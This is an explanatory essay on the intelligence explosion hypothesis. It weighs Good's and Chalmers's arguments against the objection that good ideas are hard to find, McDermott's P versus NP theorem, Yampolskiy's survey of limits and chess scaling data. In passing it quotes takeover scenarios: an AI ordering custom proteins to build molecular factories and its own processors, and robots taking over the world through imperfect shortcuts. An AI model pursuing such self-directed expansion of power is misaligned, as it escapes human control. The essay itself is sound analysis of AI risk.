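# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and the objection that good ideas are hard to find

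## The argument that a self-improving AI would quickly become omnipotent, and the objection to it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) in which each AI system designs a more capable successor that is also better at designing AI. The idea dates from the first decades of computing. In its strongest versions, the rise ends in something like omnipotence, meaning an AI that can achieve almost any goal that physics permits. The process in which AI does work that improves its successors is called recursive self-improvement. This process does not guarantee that progress speeds up, so it can happen without an explosion.

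One long-standing objection is that good ideas can be hard to find even when they are easy to check. Someone who has forgotten the code of a safe can check any code in a few seconds but may still need weeks to find the right one. If better AI designs are like that code, even a very clever machine faces a long search for each one, so its intelligence rises slowly or stops rising.

### Good's argument, and Chalmers's version in steps

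The classic statement of this argument is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965) by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

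Good added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave this out, but the novelist Vernor Vinge included it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Before Good, Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

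Good's argument takes up three sentences, and most of the difficulty hides behind "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spread it out into steps that one can dispute singly. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

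- There will be AI, before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no war, shortage or decision to stop interferes.

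Chalmers's argument for the step from AI to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Copying a human brain into software doesn't seem extendible, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument applied repeatedly. It starts with the first system that is more intelligent than its maker by some margin. If a system with that advantage can always build another with the same advantage over itself, a finite number of generations is enough to reach superintelligence. With gains of 10% a generation, and superintelligence defined as 100 times the human level (Chalmers's own illustrative figure), it takes 49 generations.

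The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack. Perhaps a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21%.

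Chalmers still finds proportionality plausible because small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. He gives the example of Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example offers some support, but not much, because it compares two people at a time when the computer was ready to be invented and doesn't show how much cleverness the thousandth improvement to it would need.

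### Four claims on the way to omnipotence

To get from Good's machine to an omnipotent one, four things have to be true, and each can fail while the ones before it hold:

1. AI can improve AI.
2. Each improvement makes the next one easier.
3. This continues far beyond human level.
4. Intelligence of that order brings almost unlimited power.

Defenders of the hypothesis agree that AI can improve AI. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel say the single absolute prerequisite for an explosion is an AI smart enough to understand its own design. By the autumn of 2026, sceptics no longer put much effort into denying that AI can help. In a debate that the economics blog Noahpinion summarised, the technologist Ramez Naam granted that AI automates parts of AI research, but only short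 ones.

The physicist David Deutsch raised an older doubt. He saw no reason to treat AI as special when the world already has billions of general intelligences, namely people. The forum page *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, which collects such objections, answers that digital minds would be fast, easy to copy and able to share goals. That is a fair argument that AI would matter, but it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate, because more researchers can also exhaust the easy discoveries sooner.

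The dispute centers on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, put the claim that it does in numbers in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, gave a compact version in 1996. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that AIs as able as humans take over the job. After two years the AIs run twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them one calendar year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes four years. Chalmers observes that infinitely many doublings would fit into that time if physics allowed it.

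The result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead needs twice as much work as the one before, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes two calendar years. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years and so on. A self-improving machine can therefore produce an explosion, steady growth or slowing growth, depending on how fast the required work increases.

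*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and describes the same range of outcomes as a fizzle, a combustion and an explosion. Yudkowsky expects the explosion. He argues that human evolution produced large gains in intelligence without needing exponentially more time for each, and that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could. The point about reinvestment seems right to many readers who doubt his conclusion. The evolutionary evidence is weaker, and Yudkowsky himself calls his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". He would attribute the middle view, in which growth is spread across the whole economy, to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he debated the question online in late 2008.

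Even if the loop accelerates for a while, it must continue long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. For Chalmers, it must continue until AI exceeds humans by about as much as humans exceed mice, while Loosemore and Goertzel set a minimum of 100 to 1,000 times human level. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks that defenders have given far too little support for the claim that growth would last this long. His example is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

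A well-known 1960 model of world population followed a curve of the same shape. It fitted past data but implied that the population would be infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Although one failed extrapolation doesn't prove anything about AI, Thorstad uses it only to show that a period of accelerating growth is poor evidence for further acceleration over several orders of magnitude.

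The last claim, about power, is separate from the rest, because a machine could be vastly better than people at designing machines and still be unable to do many of the things it was set to do. For Chalmers, a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, matters to everyone else only to the extent that it correlates with other capacities, such as the ability to do science or win wars. He suspects that enough of these capacities are correlated.

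Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a bolder case in its 2017 response to a sceptical AI researcher, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. It argues that a person in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature. A large enough lead in knowledge therefore looks like magic to those who lack it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives a more concrete illustration, in which an AI orders custom proteins from mail-order laboratories, uses them to build molecular factories and is soon making its own faster processors.

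Even so, few defenders claim literal omnipotence. Good wrote only that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind". Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits and argues that human brains are probably nowhere near them. The word "godlike" appears mostly in summaries and attacks. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an investor's essay on the sceptical side, argues that no entity has godlike powers even in pure computation, where many problems can't be solved by any known method. This is a good argument against an AI that can do anything, but it has little force against one that can do far more than people, because the same problems are hard for people too.

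### Good designs are rare

The objection that good ideas are hard to find concerns whether each improvement makes the next one easier, and therefore how far the process goes. In its strongest form, the objection is that designing a better mind requires a search among possible designs. Testing a candidate often takes modest effort, but there are astronomically many candidates and nearly all of them are useless. A more intelligent machine searches faster, but the amount of searching needed grows faster than the machine's speed, because earlier searchers have already found the easy improvements. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The early catches come from the shallows, and the fish that remain are deep and wary.

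Suppose, for example, that an AI design consists of *n* yes-or-no choices, that exactly one combination works, and that a failed combination gives no hint about the right one. There are 2 to the power *n* combinations. With 20 choices, that makes 1,048,576, and a searcher who checks one every second would try them all in about twelve days.

A machine a million times faster could try every combination of about 40 choices in the same twelve days. The extra speed adds 20 choices, because 2 to the power 20 is about a million, and another million-fold speed-up would add 20 more. With 60 choices, this machine would need over 36,000 years. Each candidate is still quick to check, so the search takes this long because there are so many of them.

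Yudkowsky, who rejects this argument's conclusion, gave one of its clearest general versions in his description of a "fizzle". If search spaces are exponentially large, an AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself gets back roughly the logarithm of *w*. Using logarithms to base 2, a billion units of work yield about 30 more. If the AI adds those 30 to the original billion, the total still yields about 30. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reaches a milder conclusion, that growth is barely faster than linear if the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. The contrast between finding and checking answers also has a strict form in computer science. As Pebblebed explains, a computer can efficiently check an answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one.

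Naam gives a version with less extreme numbers, which Gwern Branwen quotes and disputes in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. If the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, Naam says, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The new AI would be about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, since 1.4 is roughly the square root of 2, and 1.4 is 70% of 2.

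The 70% figure is odd, however, because if a team of intelligence 1 built an AI of intelligence 2, the team evidently did four units of work. Over the same period the AI can do twice as much, eight units, which produces a successor of intelligence 2.8, the square root of 8. Later generations reach 3.4 and 3.7 and level off at 4. The AI therefore does improve on itself for a few generations, though Naam's broader conclusion that there is no runaway still holds. But this calculation assumes that each generation starts from nothing. If each one instead keeps its predecessor's work and does only the additional work needed, intelligence goes from 2 to 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8, and keeps rising by a little under two units per generation indefinitely, even though the difficulty is still quadratic. Neither result is an explosion, though steady growth would still eventually leave people behind.

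### What better judgement buys

The searcher in the example with yes-or-no choices tries combinations blindly, which no engineer does. Suppose instead that judgement rules out enough options to leave, on average, 1.4 per choice rather than 2. A designer who knew the right answer to half the choices and had no idea about the rest would do roughly this well.

The number of combinations left is now 1.4 to the power *n*, and a million trials cover about 41 choices instead of 20. The blind searcher would have to become about two million times faster to get from 20 to 41. If judgement improves further and leaves only 1.1 options per choice, the same million trials cover about 145. Better judgement can therefore extend the search further than speed alone practically can, and it is presumably a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

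MIRI argues that such judgement is possible because the actual world has structure. If good designs were scattered entirely at random, no method could beat blind search, and Chollet had appealed to a mathematical result of this kind, the "no free lunch" theorem. MIRI illustrates its reply with coin tosses. A predictor that treats every sequence of tosses as equally likely still gives even odds after a thousand heads in a row. A predictor that allows for a biased coin adjusts within a few tosses and does well for any bias. A person does better still by spotting a repeated pattern such as heads, tails, tails. None of them knows the sequence in advance, but they differ in the kinds of regularity they can detect, and a machine might detect more kinds than people can.

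The example also made the search especially hard by allowing only one combination to work. If a thousand scattered combinations work, the search is about a thousand times shorter, so the searcher can handle about ten more choices in the same time. If good-enough designs make up a fixed share of all designs, the number of possible designs hardly matters. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives an example from route planning, where finding the exact shortest tour through many cities is notoriously hard. By 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. The last small improvement can take more computation than everything before it, and a self-improving AI may never need it. Branwen adds that Naam's calculations assume fixed resources, while a capable AI could obtain more computers.

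A defender of the objection can reply that with 1.4 options left per choice, the number of combinations still grows exponentially, though with a smaller base. A million-fold speed-up therefore still adds only a fixed number of choices to what the AI can search. Judgement can also be wrong, and if it rules out the right option once, the rest of the search will fail. Most importantly, somebody has to find good judgement in the first place. A rule that halves the search is itself a good idea, so if good ideas are rare, such rules are rare too.

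This last answer seems the best, and it means that the yes-or-no example can't settle the matter for either side by itself. The example shows that speed alone helps little in finding better designs, while good judgement helps a lot. It doesn't show whether better judgement makes further improvements in judgement easier, which only evidence about actual research can tell us.

### How fast, and how long each turn takes

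Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it, which could be days, months, years or decades. According to Thorstad, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days and moderate if it takes months or years, and thinks it highly likely that one or the other will happen. Both would require rapid improvement. An AI whose intelligence doubled every two years would be improving quickly by the standards of most technologies, but would still need twenty years to become a thousand times more intelligent.

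The speed of self-improvement depends on how much the AI gains from each round and how long a round takes. The forum post *Why AI may not foom* explains that the rate of improvement depends in turn on the AI's hardware and how easy it is to find further improvements, and that it matters a great deal whether the resulting doubling time is minutes or years.

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate how the same gain per step can produce very different speeds of growth, though he doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to control, because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth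 of a second, more than a thousand times faster. For AI, the corresponding contrast is between an improvement that needs a few lines of new software and one that has to wait for a chip factory.

Takeoff speed depends on how quickly improvements can be verified as well as found, because a round of self-improvement isn't complete until someone or something has established that the new system is better.

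### Cheap checking helps the machine too

The objection starts from the premise that good ideas are far harder to find than to check, but machines can do very well under those conditions. If a checker (a test suite, a proof-checking program, the result of a game) can judge a candidate in a fraction of a second, a machine can generate millions of candidates, discard the failures and learn from the successes without human involvement. According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases his case for an explosion on this. He argues that wherever people can check answers and give AIs thousands of rounds of practice, AIs have gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years, and he thinks AI research is such a field. He also estimates that an automated researcher working at ten times human speed, without nights or weekends off, would do about 50 times as much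 work in a week as a human one.

Practice of this sort can train the judgement that shortens the list of candidates, as well as speed up the search through it. In the example, this lowers the 2 towards 1.4. A wide gap between the difficulty of finding a good candidate and the difficulty of checking one therefore hurts blind search but helps a machine that learns from its failures, provided that some early candidates succeed or come close enough for it to learn from them. Practice would be useless in the example as first stated, where a near miss gives no hint.

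When ideas take a lot of time or computing to check, checking limits the speed of research. Suppose that one step of research takes nine days to find an idea and one day to check it. A machine that found ideas instantly would cut the step from ten days to one, but finding ideas faster could not shorten it further. A million checks take about twelve days at one second each, but 114 years at one hour each unless many run in parallel, which requires more computers. A new way to train an AI may need a large training run before anyone can tell whether it works. "More intelligent" is also harder to test than "wins more games", since a change that helps with one skill may damage another. One contributor to the forum thread *Would Marilyn vos Savant be proportionally more likely to destroy the world* went further and argued that no intelligence can easily verify the workings of another that is a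 level above its own. If that is right, checking gets harder as the machines improve, which weakens the objection's premise that ideas are easy to check but still slows the explosion.

Noahpinion reduces the dispute to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The difficulty of checking ideas matters too. For any particular case, such as a chess program, a chip factory or an AI company, we need to establish how many resources it took to find the good ideas, how many it took to check them, and whether the gains that followed sped up, held steady or faded.

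## McDermott's theorem: what P and NP say about self-improvement

The conjecture that P ≠ NP is an exact version of the claim that answers are harder to find than to check. In 2012 Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, argued that if the conjecture is true, the kind of self-improvement Chalmers has in mind can't exist. The proof is short, and most of the disagreement is about whether an intelligence explosion needs that kind of self-improvement.

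### Subset sum, P and NP

Finding a group of numbers among 14, 27, 31, 45, 58, 62, 79 and 83 that adds up to exactly 200 takes longer than checking a proposed answer. Adding 14, 45, 62 and 79 is enough to confirm that they work. Eight numbers form 256 possible groups, counting the empty one, and every extra number doubles the count. A computer that tests a billion groups a second needs about 18 minutes to test all the groups in a list of 40 numbers, and about 40 trillion years for a list of 100.

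Computer scientists call this the subset sum problem, and they know faster methods than trying every combination. One is to split the list in two, write down every total that each half can produce, sort both sets of totals and look for a pair that adds up to the target. This reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root, so the list of 100 takes about two weeks, if the computer has enough memory. In the earlier example of yes-or-no choices, this is equivalent to cutting the options per choice from 2 to about 1.4. But a list of 200 numbers again takes 40 trillion years. Every known exact method takes exponentially more time on the hardest lists as they get longer.

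A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. For an input of length 100, the cube is a million steps, while exponential growth, such as 2 to the power of the length, gives a 31-digit number of steps. P is the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which some method can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P.

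Subset sum is NP-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems in NP. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Satisfiability, or SAT, is also NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable in a logical formula makes the whole formula true.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. Checking a given proof is routine. If finding one took only about *n* or *n*² steps, Gödel wrote, machines could entirely replace the mathematician's effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. A proof that P = NP would therefore seriously weaken the objection that good ideas are hard to find, at least where ideas are quick to check.

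McDermott's conclusion depends on P ≠ NP, which nearly all specialists believe but nobody has yet proved. A proof would have to rule out every possible fast method, including those nobody has thought of. An article in *Frontiers of Computer Science* recently claimed to prove the stronger result that SAT takes exponential time. Allender and Williams (2025) object in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms and falls far short of a proof.

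### Extendible methods

McDermott criticized the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Chalmers uses this idea to argue that human-level AI will lead to AI that is more intelligent than any human. His steps are that people will produce AI by an extendible method, that they will soon be able to extend the method, and that extending it will yield the more intelligent system. The last two steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on whether the method will be extendible.

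Some methods of producing intelligence clearly aren't extendible. Chalmers notes that ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve the process so that it produces geniuses. Teaching is a less obvious case. During a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that the reasoning about designing machines might also apply to teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of Good's argument, in which a "superteacher" trains still better teachers and sets off a teaching explosion. He thought the parody was worth considering, but doubted that any simple extension of teacher training would produce a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching.

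Chalmers is more optimistic about AI, because programmers can improve almost any program. Even if the first AI came from copying a brain, he expects the copies would help people find an extendible method. He does not find it very plausible, as an opponent could argue, that human intelligence happens to be the highest possible or the highest that humans can create, and either would indeed be a strange coincidence.

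### From "easily improved" to P = NP

McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, objected that no method is extendible without limits. He gave the formal result its own report, *Theorem (informal statement)* (McDermott, 2012), whose full title says that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. To prove anything of the kind, he first had to replace "more intelligent" with something mathematical. He chose the ability to solve larger and larger cases of an NP-complete problem. With subset sum as the example, the argument goes like this:

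1. An extendible method starts with one program and produces a series of improved programs.
2. Each program in the series must solve every solvable case up to a certain size, and this size must grow steadily along the series. Let program number 1,000 handle all lists of up to 1,000 numbers.
3. Each program must do so in polynomial time, with the same polynomial limit for the whole series.
4. Improvement must be easy, which in this setting naturally means that producing the next program also takes only polynomial time.
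5. Anyone with a list of 1,000 numbers can now run the method for 1,000 steps and hand the list to the program that comes out. The total time is still polynomial, and the same recipe works for a list of any length.

The whole recipe would then solve subset sum in polynomial time, and since subset sum is NP-complete, P would equal NP. So if P ≠ NP, no method can meet all of these conditions.

The theorem depends on the requirement that improvement be easy. Without it, program number 1,000 could contain a giant table with the answer to every list up to its size and simply look the answer up. But filling in the table would take exponential time. The theorem covers the time taken by the whole process, including making each improved program, so it is more relevant to self-improvement than a theorem about a single program would be.

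### Whether an explosion needs such a method

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then colleagues at the institute now called MIRI, accepted that P probably differs from NP but denied that this matters, because an intelligence explosion requires a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans, not one that solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Muehlhauser later wrote that he had sent this reply to McDermott, who agreed with it, but he didn't claim it answered everything else in McDermott's paper.

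The reply seems right. Few people could solve a subset sum problem with 40 long numbers by hand in a lifetime. A machine that solved lists of 80 in ten seconds would be far ahead of them but would still fail McDermott's test, which requires polynomial time at every size. People differ greatly in intelligence, though none of them has a fast general method for NP-complete problems. Chalmers makes a similar point against the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who had argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher computational class. Chalmers answers that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so there is plenty of room for differences within it.

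Chalmers replies to McDermott that his argument requires less of extendible methods than McDermott supposes. They only have to take AI somewhat past the human level, and for this "small finite extendibility is enough". McDermott's theorem is about series that never end, so a method that allowed ten large improvements and then stopped would be compatible with it.

Chalmers adds that no single method has to go all the way to superintelligence, because more intelligent systems will keep inventing new ones. He calls this "hill-leaping", in contrast to climbing one hill step by step. This is a weak answer to the theorem, because a chain of machines that each invent the method for making the next is still one long computation if they work without outside help. If that computation met McDermott's conditions, P would equal NP, however many new methods the machines invented. The theorem loses its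 force because its conditions are too demanding, whether the machines use one method or many.

If extendible methods only get AI a little past humans, Chalmers's answer leaves the rest of the rise dependent on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent designs. He acknowledges this, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles in reply to his paper concentrated on the thesis. The objection that good ideas get harder to find directly challenges this thesis, so it still stands even though McDermott's version fails.

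He argues that even if the thesis fails and no better algorithms remain to be found, machines could still be faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years, which makes it about 158 million times faster. He says such a being might not be as far above humans as humans are above mice, but it would be at least as far above them as humans are above dogs. The example is perhaps badly chosen, because much of the Manhattan Project's time went into building and running uranium and plutonium plants, and quicker thinking would have shortened that work only a little.

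### Ways around a hard problem

McDermott's theorem is the most precise in a family of arguments from computational complexity. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out a looser and more common one. In that argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes, and people can solve only small instances of hard problems. Even the best possible AI could solve only slightly larger instances, so it would gain only slightly and the long-term consequences would be small. Branwen thinks the conclusion follows from the premises, but that nearly every premise is doubtful or false.

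One premise does not distinguish between the worst case and the typical one. In subset sum, for example, if no number on the list exceeds 1,000, a program can keep a table of every total it has reached so far. With 100 numbers there are at most 100,000 totals, and the job takes about ten million steps, or a hundredth of a second on the computer above. This method is impractical only when the numbers are very long. Branwen cites much larger successes with other NP-complete problems. Researchers have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. One planning program solved a SAT problem with 1.46 million variables and more than 141 million conditions, although the number of possible combinations has over 400,000 digits.

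Accepting an approximate answer can also avoid the difficulty. For subset sum, a polynomial-time method can always find a group whose total is within 1% of the best achievable, however long the numbers are. If the numbers are file sizes and the target is the space on a disk, hardly anyone would use more computing time to close the remaining gap.

Branwen also points out that complexity classes ignore fixed multiples. Two programs can belong to the same class even if one is a million times faster because it has better code, specialised chips or more computers. How much this helps depends on how quickly the work grows. A million-fold advantage allows problems 1,000 times as large if the work grows with the square of the problem's size, but only 20 more items if the work doubles with each added item, as in the yes-or-no example. Faster code and bigger budgets therefore help a lot with Naam's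 quadratic example but little with a truly exponential problem.

The best workaround on Branwen's list is to change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees badly can manage if somebody paints lines and barcodes on the floor. Much encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency mostly avoided this problem by intercepting computers in the mail and planting hardware in them, stealing keys, and slipping weaknesses into other people's software. Theorems about factoring don't apply to these methods. Complexity theory applies to a given problem, and much of practical intelligence consists in choosing a different one.

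Small advantages can also have large consequences. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, and Branwen remarks that it doesn't seem as good at catching mice as one might expect. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. Each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet humans came to control the planet. This is a strong reply to the view that diminishing returns make superior intelligence harmless or useless. It is less informative about how fast intelligence can improve, since evolution took many millions of years to produce these differences.

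The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, similarly argues that robots wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time to take over the world. They would only need imperfect shortcuts that are better than the imperfect ones evolution gave humans.

### Hard problems in the design of computers

Defenders of the complexity argument can fairly answer some of this by pointing out that a self-improving AI can't confine itself to easy problems, because designing computers and software involves hard ones. Laying out a circuit board includes a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of points. Managing memory includes graph colouring, the problem of giving linked items different colours from a limited set. Both are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

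Human engineers have always faced the same problems, though, and have never needed perfect solutions. They use approximate methods, and the next chip can be better than the last even if nobody will ever know the best possible layout for either. So the presence of NP-hard problems in chip design doesn't by itself show that improvement must slow down.

Good approximations also limit how much an AI can improve on existing designs. If the wiring on a chip is already within 2% of the shortest possible length, a designer of unlimited intelligence could shorten it by 2% at most. Any other well-defined task that engineers already do nearly as well as possible leaves similarly little room for improvement. Large gains then have to come from new kinds of chips or programs, for which nobody has listed the options. Complexity theory is little help in estimating how long it takes to think of one.

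### Yampolskiy's survey of limits

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gathered many other limits on self-improvement. Some are physical, since every computer needs matter and energy, but these limits are a long way off. He takes complexity more seriously than Branwen does. If P ≠ NP, he argues, some classes of problem will always have only approximate solutions, and better solutions will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence. The claim about hardware is wrong, because the idea of splitting the subset sum list in two doubled the length of list that a computer could handle in a given time, without a faster processor.

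Another result in the survey bears more directly on self-improvement. In the second of the two quadratic calculations above, each AI kept its predecessor's work and did only what was still missing. For some hard problems, researchers have proved that starting from the best solution to a nearly identical problem doesn't make the new one fundamentally easier to solve exactly in the worst case. A delivery driver who has the shortest route through 1,000 towns and must add one more may need as long to find the new shortest route as when starting from scratch. But the driver can get a very good route at once by making the smallest detour to the new town. The result is therefore a problem for a machine that must find the best solution at every generation, but it matters much less for most others.

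Yampolskiy also reports a proof by Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, that a self-improving program gains very little information. Information here means algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce something. If a program improves itself without outside input, you can reproduce its millionth version from just the first version and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 binary digits to write. The millionth version therefore contains at most about 20 more binary digits of information than the first, plus a fixed amount for the instructions.

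This is less damaging than it looks, because Mahoney's measure treats anything that could eventually be computed as already known, and so ignores the difficulty of finding it. A complete table of perfect chess moves, for example, has almost no algorithmic complexity, because a short program could compute it from the rules, given an absurd amount of time. Yet a player who owned the table would be unbeatable. The measure also no longer applies once the program can run experiments or read.

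An argument that Yampolskiy offers as an attempt at a proof contains a similar mistake. If a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a certain problem, the argument goes, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along and hasn't improved. By the same reasoning, a student who learns to solve a problem at school hasn't improved either. Takeoff speed depends on how long the solution takes, and a rewritten program may need a second where the original needed a year.

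The most serious practical limits seem to concern testing. No general procedure can test an arbitrary program for a property such as high intelligence. This result doesn't rule out testing programs designed for a purpose, but it is still hard to compare systems with different skills and to test intelligence above the tester's own level. Yampolskiy adds that small errors with no visible effect may accumulate over generations until something breaks. An AI might avoid some of these problems by testing its successors on tasks with clear results, but if it tested too little, it could produce a worse successor without detecting it.

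### What the theorem rules out

If P ≠ NP, no endless process of improvement that uses little computation can produce programs that quickly solve every case of an NP-complete problem. In that case, no AI could find every solution it is able to check with little more computation than checking takes. Branwen accepts this limit, writing that complexity classes show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. Good's and Chalmers's arguments for an intelligence explosion do not require an AI free of this limit.

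McDermott's theorem leaves takeoff speed almost entirely open. P ≠ NP is compatible with all three outcomes in the earlier example of AIs that double their own speed: an explosion, steady growth and slowing growth. To choose between them, we would have to know how hard it is to find the next improvement to an actual AI system. That is a question about particular, typical cases, while the theorem is about the worst case of a problem chosen because its worst case is so hard.

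A proof that P = NP would not guarantee an explosion either. The polynomial-time method might take *n* to the power 100 steps, which is too many to carry out even for an input of length 10. A problem is also in NP only if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, as in subset sum, where the check is to add up the chosen numbers. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a new design will make a more intelligent machine.

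## Chess programs: what more search and self-play buy

You can test whether a new chess program is better than an old one by having them play each other a few hundred times and counting the points. Checking who won takes almost no effort, and nobody can dispute the result. If machines can improve quickly at anything, they should be able to do so at chess. Even so, critics of the intelligence explosion hypothesis cite chess as often as its defenders do.

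### Elo ratings and the value of a doubling

The Elo system turns game results into ratings, and only the difference between two ratings matters. A rating lead of 400 means odds of ten to one, and in general the odds are 10 to the power of the lead divided by 400. These are odds for points scored in games, with a draw counting as half a win, so a player with a rating lead of 100 is expected to score 64% of the points. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. By July 2021 the best program was rated 3547, which makes it about a 46-to-one favourite over Carlsen at that peak.

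Those two ratings come from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Programs with ten times as much computing power were on average 242 points stronger, or about 73 points for each doubling. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on 200 points for a tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling. Peter Osterlund's *Elo versus speed* gives programmers' old rule of thumb as 50 to 70 per doubling. A fair round figure from these estimates is 60 points per doubling.

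Each gain takes a lot of computation because of the way programs search. A program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then evaluates the positions it reaches. If each player has ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead (counting both sides) means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Every further move multiplies the work by ten, much as every further yes-or-no choice doubled it in the earlier example. Judgement helps here as it did there. A program that could rule out half the moves without searching them would see between eight and nine moves ahead for the same million positions.

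The 60 points are only an average. The forum post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment in which Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, played copies of itself that had half as much computing. Halving the computing lowered its rating by 14 points when the program started from about 17 million positions per move, and by 335 points when it started from about 8,500.

The gain from doubling computing also depends on the ideas in the program. Thompson and colleagues find that computing accounts for 88% of the variation in strength. This probably understates the programmers' contribution, because algorithms improved over the same decades as computers and a comparison across years can't easily separate the two. According to the Stockfish experiment, a home computer of 1997 could have played at about Kasparov's level with 2016 software. Deep Blue needed 480 specialised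 processors to reach that level, and home computers running the software of their own day didn't reach it until about 2006.

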